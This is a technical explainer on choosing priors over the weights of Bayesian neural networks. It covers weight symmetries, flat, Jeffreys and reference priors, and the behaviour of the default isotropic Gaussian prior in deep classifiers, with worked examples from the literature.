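# Priors over the weights of deep neural networks, and what is used in their place

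## What is a prior over a network's parameters?

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution over unknown quantities, chosen before seeing the data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give another distribution, the posterior, which describes the remaining uncertainty. This is easiest in models with a few unknowns that each stand for something in the world, such as a rate or a slope. A deep neural network has millions of unknowns, and nobody can say what most of them stand for, so researchers disagree about whether a sensible prior over them is possible.

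### From pixels to class probabilities

Take a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, among them cat, ship and truck. Its input is a list of pixel values $x$. A colour image 32 pixels on each side has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them. The network transforms this list in a series of layers, which Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, write as

$$g^{(\ell)} = W^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad h^{(\ell)} = \phi\big(g^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h^{(0)} = x.$$

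Here $\ell$ numbers the layers, $h^{(\ell)}$ is the list of values that layer $\ell$ outputs, and $W^{(\ell)}$ is the layer's table of weights, including the constants (biases) it adds. The function $\phi$ applies a simple nonlinear operation to each entry; a common choice replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces ten scores. A final step exponentiates each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving the class probabilities, ten positive numbers that sum to one.

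If the first layer has 1,000 units and each unit takes in every pixel value, that layer alone has about 3.1 million weights. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, need fewer weights because they apply the same small set across the whole picture, but deep ones still have millions. Stacking all the weights gives one long vector $w$ with $d$ entries. For a fixed architecture, $w$ completely determines the function from pixels to probabilities.

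Conventional training looks for one good value of $w$. It starts from random numbers, measures how badly the network predicts the labels of the training images, moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats these last two steps many thousands of times. The result is a single weight vector, which gives a single set of probabilities for any image. Bayesians are bothered that this includes images unlike anything in the training set. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrates the alternative with a model trained on a sine curve between −π and π. Outside that range its predictions are wrong, but it also outputs a standard deviation that grows as the input moves away from the training data, so a user can tell where to stop trusting the curve.

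### Bayes' rule for weights

Let $D$ be the training data, $n$ images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with their labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Bayes' rule for the weights is

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw.$$

The prior $p(w)$ is a probability density over all possible weight vectors. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the labels in the training set. If the labels are independent given the images and weights, the likelihood is the product of $n$ factors $p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$, each of which is the probability the network gives to the correct class of one image. The posterior $p(w \mid D)$ is large for weight vectors that fit the labels well and are not improbable under the prior.

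The denominator $p(D)$, called the marginal likelihood or evidence, is the probability of the training labels averaged over weight vectors drawn from the prior. It is the same for every $w$, so it does not affect which weight vectors are more probable than others, but it depends on the prior and the architecture.

To classify a new image $x^*$, a Bayesian does not pick a weight vector. The predictive distribution for its label $y^*$ is an average over all of them:

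$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

A network that makes its predictions in this way is a Bayesian neural network. The cheaper option is to keep only the weight vector at which the posterior density is highest, the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate,

$$w_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\max_w \big[\log p(D \mid w) + \log p(w)\big],$$

and to predict with that one. Leaving out the second term gives the maximum likelihood estimate, in which the prior has no role.

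Suppose that only three weight vectors were possible, with posterior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that for a blurry photograph they give the class "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.30. The MAP estimate is the first vector, which gives 0.95. The predictive distribution gives 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.30, or about 0.72. This average takes account of the disagreement among the three vectors, all of which are compatible with the training data to some degree. In *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*, MacKay (1992) argued that a classifier's output should be this average. He proposed a simple approximation to the integral, which "moderates" the outputs of the most probable network, and found that it improved performance.

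These formulas depend only on the likelihood and the prior. The architecture and the output probabilities determine the likelihood, but the prior must be specified separately. In the orthodox view, as Fortuin (2021) describes it in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, the prior should reflect what the modeller believes about the parameters before seeing any data.

### A prior that someone can defend

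In a small model this demand is quite reasonable. McElreath (2023), in *Statistical Rethinking 2023*, a lecture course on Bayesian statistics, works through a regression of adults' body weight on their height, using census data that Nancy Howell collected among the !Kung San. (Body weight in kilograms has nothing to do with the weights of a network; the clash of words is unfortunate.) The model has three unknowns:

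$$W_i \sim \text{Normal}(\mu_i, \sigma), \qquad \mu_i = \alpha + \beta H_i.$$

$W_i$ is the body weight of person $i$ in kilograms, and $H_i$ is their height in centimetres. The slope $\beta$ is the expected difference in body weight, in kilograms, for each extra centimetre of height. The intercept $\alpha$ is the expected body weight at height zero, and $\sigma$ measures how far individuals scatter around the line.

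McElreath chooses a prior for each unknown and explains why. The slope has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. It is positive because taller people are heavier on average, and below one because a person's weight in kilograms is a smaller number than their height in centimetres. The intercept has a normal prior around zero with a standard deviation of 10 kilograms, because someone of no height would have no weight. The scatter has to be positive, so its prior is uniform from 0 to 10.

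The merit of these choices is that one can argue with them. The uniform prior on the slope, for instance, gives a slope of 1.1 zero density, so its posterior density will also be zero whatever the data. A critic who thought such a slope possible would know to change that prior.

McElreath also checks the three priors jointly before using the data. He draws values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at random from their priors and plots the resulting lines for heights between 130 and 170 centimetres. This simulates from the prior predictive distribution, the distribution of the model's predictions before it is fitted to data. Some of the lines are absurd. With an intercept of zero and a slope of 0.05, an adult of 160 centimetres would weigh 8 kilograms. Common knowledge of adult weights is enough to show that this is wrong and that a narrower range for the slope would fix it.

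### One weight in the seventh layer

A plausible range is hard to give for a single weight in the image classifier, such as the entry in row 40, column 212 of the seventh layer's table. This weight multiplies the output of unit 212 in the sixth layer, and the product is added to the sum at unit 40 in the seventh. The weight has no physical unit. The value it multiplies depends on the pixels through every layer below, and the sum affects the classifier's output only through the layers above. Very different settings of the weights can also compute the same function. An engineer who has trained many classifiers may know that such weights usually end up small, but this only describes how training runs tend to finish. It gives no reason why this weight should be 0.03 rather than −0.2 if the network is to tell cats from trucks.

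Neal (1994) wrote in his doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, that the prior over a network's parameters "has no obvious relation to our prior knowledge". Chang (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, likewise writes that the weights "have no intuitive interpretation". *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the problem to the surplus of parameters, which obscures how a distribution over weights relates to the data.

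What most people do in this situation is to use a default, the isotropic Gaussian prior:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert w \rVert^2}{2\tau^2}\Big).$$

Here $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the weights, and $\tau$ is a standard deviation that they share. Under this prior the weights are independent and normal with mean zero. Chang attributes its popularity to its mathematical properties and the simple form of its logarithm. In the regression, the prior for each of the three unknowns was justified separately, but this prior is usually chosen for convenience, and a single number $\tau$ determines it for several million unknowns.

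In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that weight priors have a reputation for being meaningless, but they still advocate the isotropic Gaussian. Their reason is that when a network has more units than it needs, the posterior distributions of individual weights come to resemble the prior.

### Computing the posterior

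Even after a prior is chosen, the posterior over a network's weights is hard to compute. Valdenegro-Toro notes that uncertainty is fairly easy to work out for simple linear models, sometimes exactly. The regression could also be solved by brute force, since a grid with 100 candidate values for each of the three unknowns has a million points, which a laptop can handle. With a million weights and only two candidate values for each, the grid would have $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ points. The integrals for $p(D)$ and for the predictive distribution run over the same space, so researchers approximate. Four methods recur in the experiments on priors.

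- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weight vector as the position of a particle, gives it a random push, follows its motion over a landscape whose low ground is high posterior density, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that makes the visited positions follow the posterior in the long run.
- Stochastic-gradient sampling works out each step from a small random batch of the training data and adds noise, so that the weights keep wandering through the posterior and do not settle at one point.
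- Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts its means and variances until it is as close to the posterior as that family allows.
- The Laplace approximation finds the MAP estimate and places a Gaussian there, with a spread that matches the curvature of the log posterior at that point.

These methods differ in how much computation they need and how accurate they are. Chang (2021) dismissed Monte Carlo sampling as too slow for deep learning, because every iteration goes through all the data and the number of iterations grows very quickly with the number of weights. Kobialka and colleagues consider variational and similar approximations rather crude and point to recent progress in scaling up samplers. For one of their illustrations, they drew 10 million samples from the posterior. The accuracy of the method matters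 when judging a prior, because a Bayesian network that predicts badly may have a bad prior or a bad approximation to its posterior, and you can't tell which from the predictions alone.

### Origins

Much of this framework dates from the early 1990s. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, put error bars on the weights and outputs of networks and used the marginal likelihood to compare models. His procedure could also set the variance of the prior from the data. Neal (1992), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics*, used sampling instead. He simulated a dynamical system whose long-run distribution is the posterior and averaged the outputs of the many networks it visited, which he presented as a remedy for the overfitting that comes from searching for one "optimal" weight vector. Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing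 the Description Length of the Weights*, developed an early relative of variational inference. They added Gaussian noise to each weight and adapted the noise level during learning, trading prediction error against the amount of information in the weights. In his thesis of October 1994, Neal identified two obstacles to Bayesian learning in networks: the obscure meaning of the prior and the amount of computation the integration requires. Both are still topics of research.

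### Three separate questions

Arguments about weight priors tend to run together three questions that can have different answers.

McElreath chooses the prior for his slope for reasons he can state and defend. Can anyone do the same for a network's weights? The answer depends on what people know about the weights and whether they can express it as a prior. Even if nobody can, that would not show that Bayesian networks predict badly, since a prior that nobody can justify may still happen to work.

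Reviews differ on how much the choice of prior affects predictions. Chang reports that the details of a weight prior can have a relatively minor effect on predictive performance. Fortuin warns that in high-dimensional models the prior can strongly influence the posterior, and that a bad one can damage the whole inference. Experiments can settle much of this question, at least for particular networks and datasets.

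The formula for the predictive distribution integrates over the weights $w$ and gives probabilities for the label of a new image. Someone who wants only those probabilities, and not the values of individual weights, could in principle obtain them without putting a prior, or any other distribution, on the weights.

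## Why is it hard to choose a prior over millions of weights?

McElreath based his priors on what he already knew about people's heights and body weights. Someone who can't do this for a network can instead apply a formal rule that derives a prior from the model itself. Both approaches have problems in deep networks, largely because so many different weight vectors compute the same function.

### When a weight has a meaning

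In the very smallest networks, one can say what each weight does. Herbert Lee, in *A Noninformative Prior for Neural Networks* (2003), starts with one input $x$ and one hidden unit:

$$\hat y = \beta_0 + \frac{\beta_1}{1+\exp(-\gamma_0-\gamma_1 x)}.$$

With $\beta_0 = 1$, $\beta_1 = 2$, $\gamma_0 = -6$ and $\gamma_1 = 10$, the output rises from 1 to 3 along an S-shaped curve with its midpoint at $x = 0.6$. The lower level is $\beta_0$, the height of the rise is $\beta_1$, the midpoint is $-\gamma_0/\gamma_1$, and $\gamma_1$ controls the steepness. Anyone who knew roughly where and how fast $y$ rises could put a defensible prior on all four parameters.

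A second hidden unit can make the weights impossible to guess from the data. Lee fits a two-unit network to measurements of the force on a motorcyclist's head in the milliseconds after a crash. The fit is good, but the two units' S-curves have almost the same position and slope, and their scale is about a hundred times that of the data. They nearly cancel, and the remainder is the fitted curve. Lee adds that even a mild prior preference for small weights would usually rule this fit out, and the network would then need more hidden units to fit the data as well.

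In a companion paper, *Priors for Neural Networks* (2003), Lee cites an example by Robinson in which two three-unit networks produce very similar curves with completely different weights.

### Many weight vectors, one function

Different weight vectors can give exactly the same output for every possible input. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) lists three well-known symmetries that cause this.

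The simplest symmetry is permutation. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of 64 units has 64! orderings, about 1.27 × 10⁸⁹, so each function the network can compute has at least that many weight vectors, unless some units are identical. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) notes that convolutional networks have the same symmetry in their channels, the feature maps that each layer outputs.

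When the nonlinearity $\phi$ is an odd function such as tanh, for which $\phi(-z) = -\phi(z)$, flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit leaves the network's output unchanged. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) credits this sign-flip symmetry to Chen and colleagues in 1993. A layer of 64 tanh units has 2⁶⁴ combinations of flips, which brings the number of equivalent weight settings for that layer to about 2.3 × 10¹⁰⁸.

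The ReLU is a nonlinearity that replaces negative values with zero, so multiplying a ReLU unit's input by any positive $c$ also multiplies its output by $c$. One can therefore multiply the unit's incoming weights by $c$, divide its outgoing weights by $c$, and keep the same function. This rescaling makes the number of equivalent weight vectors infinite.

These symmetries limit the beliefs anyone can express in a prior. An engineer may be confident that some unit in a layer will come to respond to whiskers, but she has no reason to think it will be unit 12 rather than unit 50. Her prior therefore has to treat all 64 units alike, so the prior of any single weight does not reflect her belief about whiskers.

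The symmetries also help in choosing a prior. Kobialka and colleagues regard priors that respect a network's symmetries as the principled baseline for someone who cares only about the function. Such a prior must have equal variances within a layer to respect permutation symmetry, and must be centred on zero to respect sign-flip symmetry. The isotropic Gaussian meets both requirements but, like every other usable prior, it is affected by rescaling. For a unit with one incoming weight $w_1$ and one outgoing weight $w_2$, a prior unaffected by rescaling must give the range $1 \le |w_1| < 2$ the same probability as $2 \le |w_1| < 4$, since doubling $w_1$ and halving $w_2$ turns one into the other. The same goes for $4 \le |w_1| < 8$ and so on, and infinitely many equal probabilities would add up to more than one unless they were all zero.

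Symmetries also complicate the posterior. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) describes training 10,000 networks, each with two hidden units, on data that a straight line can separate. The main peak in the distribution of the output weights appeared twice, once for each ordering of the units.

### A network with two weights

A network small enough to solve by hand shows what a prior on weights implies about functions. It has one input, one hidden unit, no biases and no nonlinearity:

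$$f(x) = w_1 w_2 x.$$

This is a straight line through the origin with slope $b = w_1 w_2$, so two weights do the work of one. Give them independent normal priors with mean zero and variance $t^2$. To find the resulting prior on the slope, fix $w_1 = w$, note that $w_2$ must then equal $b/w$, and integrate over $w$:

$$p(b) = \frac{1}{2\pi t^2}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{1}{|w|}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{w^2 + b^2/w^2}{2t^2}\Big)\,dw.$$

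The factor $1/|w|$ comes from the change of variable from $w_2$ to $b$. The integrand is the same for $w$ and $-w$, so it is enough to double the positive half. Substituting $w^2 = |b|e^{u}$ turns $w^2 + b^2/w^2$ into $2|b|\cosh u$ and $dw/w$ into $du/2$, which leaves

$$p(b) = \frac{1}{2\pi t^2}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-|b|\cosh u/t^2}\,du = \frac{1}{\pi t^2}\,K_0\!\Big(\frac{|b|}{t^2}\Big),$$

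where $K_0$ is a modified Bessel function of the second kind. It goes to infinity at zero, like a logarithm, and for large arguments it falls off roughly exponentially, much more slowly than a normal density. The slope has mean zero and variance $t^4$. For $t = 1$, its density compares with that of a normal distribution of the same variance as follows:

| Slope $b$ | Density when $w_1$ and $w_2$ are normal | Density when $b$ itself is normal |
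|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.0036 | 0.00013 |

So two ordinary bell curves on the weights imply a fairly specific prior on the line, under which the slope is probably very close to zero but occasionally large. Someone who chose the bell curves for convenience may not have intended this.

The MAP estimate brings out a related effect. The log prior of the two weights is, up to a constant, $-(w_1^2 + w_2^2)/2t^2$, which acts as a penalty on the sum of their squares (an L2 penalty). Many pairs of weights give the same slope, and the MAP estimate will use the pair with the smallest penalty. Since $(|w_1| - |w_2|)^2$ cannot be negative,

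$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 \;\ge\; 2|w_1 w_2| = 2|b|,$$

with equality when both weights have absolute value $\sqrt{|b|}$. The smallest penalty that achieves slope $b$ is therefore $|b|/t^2$. A Gaussian prior on the slope itself would give a penalty proportional to $b^2$.

An absolute-value penalty defines the lasso, a regression method that sets weak coefficients exactly to zero. If least squares gives a slope of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.5, and $t = 1$, the penalty $|b|$ moves the estimate to zero, whereas a Gaussian prior on the slope with the same variance would give 0.16. For a least-squares slope of 2 with the same standard error, the two estimates are 1.75 and 1.6. Statisticians have used the equivalence in the other direction. *High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Implicit Regularization* (2019) credits Hoff (2017) with rewriting the lasso by splitting each coefficient into a product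 of two factors. Kobialka and colleagues point out that the balancing of incoming and outgoing weights also holds for ReLU units, provided that their biases are not penalised.

The MAP estimate also depends on the coordinates. The prior density of the slope $b$ is infinite at $b = 0$, where the likelihood is positive, so the posterior density is infinite there too. In the second case above, the most probable pair of weights gives a slope of 1.75, while the most probable slope is 0. The predictive distribution doesn't depend on the coordinates, because an average over the posterior is the same in either set.

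### Conjugate and flat priors

Without beliefs about the weights, one could still choose a prior by a rule such as conjugacy, but in a neural network this works for the last layer at best. A conjugate prior belongs to the same family of distributions as the posterior, so the data only update a few numbers. For example, a normal prior on the slope of a regression with normal noise of known variance is conjugate, because the posterior is also normal. Lee observes that, with the hidden weights held fixed, fitting the output weights of a regression network is an ordinary linear regression. Conjugacy fails for the hidden weights because they sit inside nonlinear functions, and it fails for a classifier's last layer because of the final exponentiating step. Even where conjugacy works, it only selects a family, and someone still has to choose the prior's mean and variance.

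A flat prior gives every weight vector the same density. Over an unbounded space this density has an infinite integral, so statisticians call the prior improper. An improper prior is acceptable if the posterior is still proper, meaning that likelihood times prior has a finite integral. This is usually true in linear regression, but in the two-weight network no amount of data can make the posterior proper. The region where the slope lies between 1 and 2 is a pair of strips between hyperbolas. At each $w_1$ they have a width of $1/|w_1|$, so their total area is $2\int_0^\infty dw_1/w_1$, which is infinite. The likelihood stays above some positive constant throughout that region, so its integral is infinite too. Rescaling also makes the posterior improper under a flat prior in any ReLU network.

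Networks without this symmetry can fail for other reasons. In the logistic units Lee considers, the S-curves above, the curve approaches a step as $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_1$ grow together in a fixed ratio. Once it is close to a step, increasing them further hardly changes the likelihood. An image classifier that gets every training image right has a similar problem, because multiplying its last-layer weights by any number above one only makes it more confident in the correct answers.

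Lee's remedy is to cut off the offending regions. His prior for a regression network is flat in the weights and proportional to $1/\sigma^2$ in the noise variance, with two restrictions. No weight may exceed 100,000 in absolute value, and the outputs of the hidden units on the training data may not be too close to linearly dependent (he requires a certain determinant to exceed 0.0001). The exact cut-offs matter little, since a computer cannot distinguish the logistic function from 1 once its argument exceeds about 40. Lee compared this prior with the more elaborate hierarchical prior that Neal had developed, which has extra layers of unknown variances:

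| Test set | Measure | Lee's flat prior | Neal's hierarchical prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm position | mean squared error | 0.00501 | 0.00549 |
| Age of abalone | mean squared error | 3.93 | 3.89 |
| California house prices | mean squared error | 3.65 × 10⁹ | 6.10 × 10⁹ |
| Diabetes | wrong classifications | 19.6% | 20.2% |
| Loan decisions | wrong classifications | 31% | 29% |

Apart from the house prices, the differences are small, amounting to about two women out of 332 on the diabetes data. So a prior that encodes no knowledge can predict about as well as a carefully structured one. But these networks were tiny. The diabetes network had four inputs and one hidden unit, for a total of seven weights, and was trained on 200 cases. Lee had chosen that size with a separate search over models, and he warns that his prior doesn't shrink weights, which increases the risk of overfitting.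 In a network with millions of weights and fewer training images than weights, the prior would have to limit overfitting, which Lee did by keeping the network small.

### The Jeffreys prior

Flat priors have another defect, which is that a prior flat in $w$ is not flat in, say, $w^3$. Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that avoids this. It uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the model's probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. For a classifier its entry in row $k$ and column $l$ is

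$$I(w)_{kl} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{y} p(y \mid x_i, w)\,\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x_i, w)}{\partial w_k}\,\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x_i, w)}{\partial w_l},$$

and the Jeffreys prior is

$$p_J(w) \propto \sqrt{\det I(w)}.$$

If two people describe the same models with different parameters and both apply the rule, they assign the same relative probability to any set of models. For a coin with probability $w$ of heads, the rule gives a density proportional to $1/\sqrt{w(1-w)}$.

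In the two-weight network with normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the matrix is

$$I(w_1, w_2) = \frac{\overline{x^2}}{\sigma^2}\begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & w_1 w_2 \\ w_1 w_2 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $\overline{x^2}$ is the average squared input. Its determinant is $w_1^2 w_2^2 - w_1^2 w_2^2 = 0$, whatever the weights. The matrix is singular everywhere because one can always move along the hyperbola of constant slope without changing the predictions. The rule then yields a density of zero at every point, which is no prior at all. One could rescue it here by switching to the slope, on which the Jeffreys prior is flat, but nobody has a comparable set of non-redundant coordinates for a deep network.

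Each ReLU unit adds a direction of this kind. With several million weights, the matrix must also be singular because there are too few training images. Ten class probabilities that sum to one can vary in nine independent ways, so 50,000 images give it a rank of at most 450,000.

The matrix's size would be an obstacle even if it were not singular. The 3.1 million weights in the classifier's first layer alone would need a matrix of over nine trillion entries, or nearly 40 terabytes at four bytes each. A standard determinant calculation would take about 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and a sampler would have to repeat it at every step because the matrix changes with the weights. *Alleviating prior dependencies for DESI DR1 clustering fits through reparameterization* (2026), an analysis of galaxy survey data, states that the determinant can require a prohibitive amount of computation even for dozens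 of correlated parameters.

Lee derived the Jeffreys prior for a regression network with one layer of logistic units, where the Fisher information matrix is not singular everywhere. The prior contains the noise precision (the reciprocal of $\sigma^2$) raised to a power of about half the number of weights. This power is 11.5 with two inputs and six hidden units, and it would be about 500,000 with a million weights, so a prior meant to be neutral would have an extreme preference for tiny noise. Jeffreys himself had recommended treating different classes of parameters separately in such cases, and then the power no longer grows with the number of weights. But Lee shows that both versions, like the flat prior, still give improper posteriors unless one truncates the parameter space.

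### Reference priors and "Deep Reference Priors"

In 1979 José Bernardo proposed to choose the prior that the data will change the most. A reference prior maximises the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between posterior and prior:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(w \mid D)\,\Vert\,\pi(w)\big)\big].$$

The expectation is taken over the datasets that the model and the prior predict. With one parameter and unlimited data, the reference prior is the Jeffreys prior. With a limited number of observations, it can be discrete. For a single coin toss, it puts probability one half on a coin that always lands heads and one half on a coin that always lands tails, since one toss then reveals which coin it is. With more tosses planned, the prior spreads over more values, but only finitely many.

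*Deep Reference Priors* (Gao, Ramesh and Chaudhari, 2022) makes use of this oddity. It represents the prior by $K$ equally probable points, each a complete network, and adjusts them all by gradient descent to increase the objective. For unlabelled images, the objective is higher when each network is confident but the networks disagree with one another. As a demonstration, the paper computes a prior with 3,000 points for telling handwritten threes from fives in the MNIST digit collection. The networks' predictions were similar at the start and widely spread by the end.

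Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. Given 50 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the remaining training images without labels, the method classified 85.5% of test images correctly, and with 1,000 labels it reached 93.5%. FixMatch, an established method for learning from partly labelled data, reached 86.2% with 40 labels and 94.3% with 1,000. On pairs of tasks from CIFAR-100, the reference prior did much better than fine-tuning. In one case it reached 86% and fine-tuning reached 66%, though the fine-tuned network had no access to the new task's unlabelled images.

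These results are respectable, but the computation departs a long way from the 1979 principle. The prior consisted of four networks, and its order, the number of observations it assumes, was two. Gao and colleagues used 0.1 for a constant that the definition fixes at 1. They also merged the prior and the labelled data into one training objective, which they acknowledge is not the correct posterior. And they used an existing technique that stops the network from revising its more reliable predictions; without it, accuracy fell to 10%, the level of guessing. The experiments show that the reference-prior objective is a useful guide for training with few labels, but a prior on four networks doesn't represent ignorance about the weights, because it excludes practically every function the architecture can compute.

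### Judging the prior together with the likelihood

Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The Prior Can Often Only Be Understood in the Context of the Likelihood*, object to the search for neutral rules in general. In principle the prior comes before any model of the measurements, but they argue that in practice almost every default prior already relies on the likelihood, and that the Jeffreys prior does so by definition. A prior's effect on an analysis depends on the model and data used with it.

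One example is a survey of about 3,000 people in which the share of daughters was 8 percentage points higher for the most attractive parents than for the others, with a standard error of 3.3. Under a flat prior, there is a 99.2% probability that attractive parents are more likely to have girls, and a 50% probability that the difference exceeds 8 points. But the share of girls among births is very stable at about 48.5%, and known differences between groups are around half a point or less. A normal prior with a standard deviation of half a point reduces the estimate to 0.2 points, give or take 0.5. Using the flat prior in effect meant assuming that huge differences were plausible, which would have been harmless if the survey had been used to look for a difference of 5 points or more.

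The same normal prior on each weight gives a bell-shaped prior on the slope when the model has one weight, but a prior with a spike at zero when the slope is the product of two weights. Whether a normal prior on a weight is sensible therefore depends on the network's architecture.

Gelman and colleagues also discuss models in which the data narrow the parameters down to a surface but never to a point. The prior then determines how probability spreads along that surface, however much data arrives. For exact symmetries, this doesn't affect predictions, because every point on the hyperbola $w_1 w_2 = b$ gives the same line. It does affect them when weight vectors agree on all the training images but disagree on new ones, because the prior then determines the relative probabilities of those vectors. Gelman and colleagues handle a two-parameter case of this problem by changing coordinates, but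 know of no general technique for finding such problem areas in more complex models.

They recommend asking whether the prior could generate the kind of data one expects to see, instead of following formal rules. To check this, one simulates from the prior predictive distribution, as McElreath did with his regression lines, and rejects priors that produce absurd results. They favour weakly informative priors, which rule out strange data-generating processes without encoding everything an expert knows. They also want the fitted model to predict new data well, and warn against relying on the marginal likelihood when the prior is a loose default. Widening a prior's standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 can leave the posterior practically unchanged but cut the marginal likelihood by a factor of ten.

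For the image classifier, the check would be to draw all the weights from the prior, run some photographs through the resulting network, and look at the class probabilities. This requires an opinion about what an untrained classifier should predict, rather than about individual weights, and people have fewer opinions about that than about adult body weights. Most would reject a prior if nearly every network drawn from it gave every photograph a probability close to 1 of showing a ship. But many different weight priors without such obvious failures could pass the check, which is one reason some researchers prefer to state the prior over functions directly.

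## What does the standard Gaussian prior assume about the network?

An isotropic Gaussian prior can produce untrained classifiers that assign a probability close to 1 to the same class, such as "ship", for every photograph, depending on the prior's standard deviation $\tau$ and the network's width and depth.

### Why the Gaussian became the default

The Gaussian is convenient partly because a computer can draw millions of independent normal numbers almost instantly. According to *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, people also regard it as uninformative. Fortuin reports a more principled defence, that modellers should express their assumptions through the architecture. For example, a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole picture, and this builds in the assumption that a feature looks the same wherever it appears. Early studies on small networks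 gave this view some support, since they found no conclusive evidence against Gaussian priors.

In a typical application from the oil industry, *Bayesian Neural Networks for Virtual Flow Metering*, Grimstad, Hotvedt and colleagues (2021) estimate the flow from 60 wells using pressures, temperatures and other readings taken at a valve. They put independent normal priors on all the weights, which they call "non-physical". They put a separate prior on the measurement noise, which engineers know something about. Continuous flow meters are often off by around 10%, and periodic well tests by as little as 1 or 2%.

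Calling this prior "uninformative" is misleading, because it nearly fixes the length of the weight vector. With a million weights and $\tau = 1$, the sum of the squared weights has a mean of 1,000,000 and a standard deviation of about 1,400, so the length is 1,000, give or take 0.7. The density is highest at the zero vector, but the region around zero has so little volume that nearly all draws land in a thin spherical shell far from it. Fortuin objects that this shell rarely reflects anything the modeller knows and can severely bias the inference. The length also affects the scale of a ReLU network's outputs. In a 20-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight multiplies the scores by $2^{20}$, or about a million.

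### How variance passes through the layers

Consider a unit with $n$ inputs $h_1, \dots, h_n$, each with second moment (average square) $q$. The number $n$ is the unit's fan-in. If the weights have mean zero and variance $v$, the sum $g = \sum_i w_i h_i$ has second moment

$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}[w_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[h_i^2] = n\,v\,q.$$

The cross terms vanish because the weights are independent of each other and average zero. The distribution of $g$ is symmetric around zero, and the ReLU keeps only the positive half, which halves the second moment. From one layer to the next, therefore,

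$$q_{\ell} = \frac{n\,v}{2}\, q_{\ell-1}.$$

In a convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters and 64 input channels, each unit takes in 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 values. With unit-variance weights, the signal's second moment grows by a factor of 288 per layer. After ten layers the typical signal is about two trillion times larger, and the final softmax will give one class a probability indistinguishable from 1. A weight variance of 2/576 (a standard deviation of about 0.059) keeps the second moment constant.

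The standard deviation has to stay close to that value. Halving it makes the signal about a thousand times smaller after ten layers, so the classifier gives every class a probability close to 10% whatever the picture. Doubling it makes the signal about a thousand times larger, and the classifier becomes certain again.

No single $\tau$ suits the whole network, because the right standard deviation also differs between layers. The first convolutional layer takes in only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 values per unit and needs a standard deviation of 0.27. People often make the standard deviation inversely proportional to the square root of the layer's width. The rule of setting the variance to 2 divided by the fan-in comes from 2015 work by He and colleagues on choosing the random weights from which training starts.

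### Drawing classifiers from the prior

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) carried out the check that Gelman and colleagues recommend. They drew all the weights of a ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional classifier, from a normal distribution with variance 1. They then ran the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images through the network and averaged the class probabilities over the images.

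For a typical draw of weights from the prior, the class probabilities averaged over images were concentrated on a few of the ten classes. This can only happen if nearly all images get a high probability for those same classes, so the network's output depends little on what is in the picture. Those classes vary from draw to draw, and the average over 100 draws was close to uniform.

For a single photograph, the prior predictive distribution looks sensible, at roughly 10% per class. The fault appears when two photographs are considered together. In an extreme version, each network drawn from the prior would assign every image to a single class with 100% probability, with all ten classes equally likely to be that class. Learning that the first image is a truck would then rule out every network except those that always predict "truck", and the probability that the second image is a truck would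 rise from 10% to 100%, which is not a reasonable inference from one labelled photograph.

Wenzel and colleagues repeated the experiment with the weight variance scaled to 2 divided by the fan-in and a bias variance of 1, but each network drawn from the prior still favored the same classes for all images. They suspected the biases, since each one influences many later units, but reducing their standard deviation to one millionth did not change the result.

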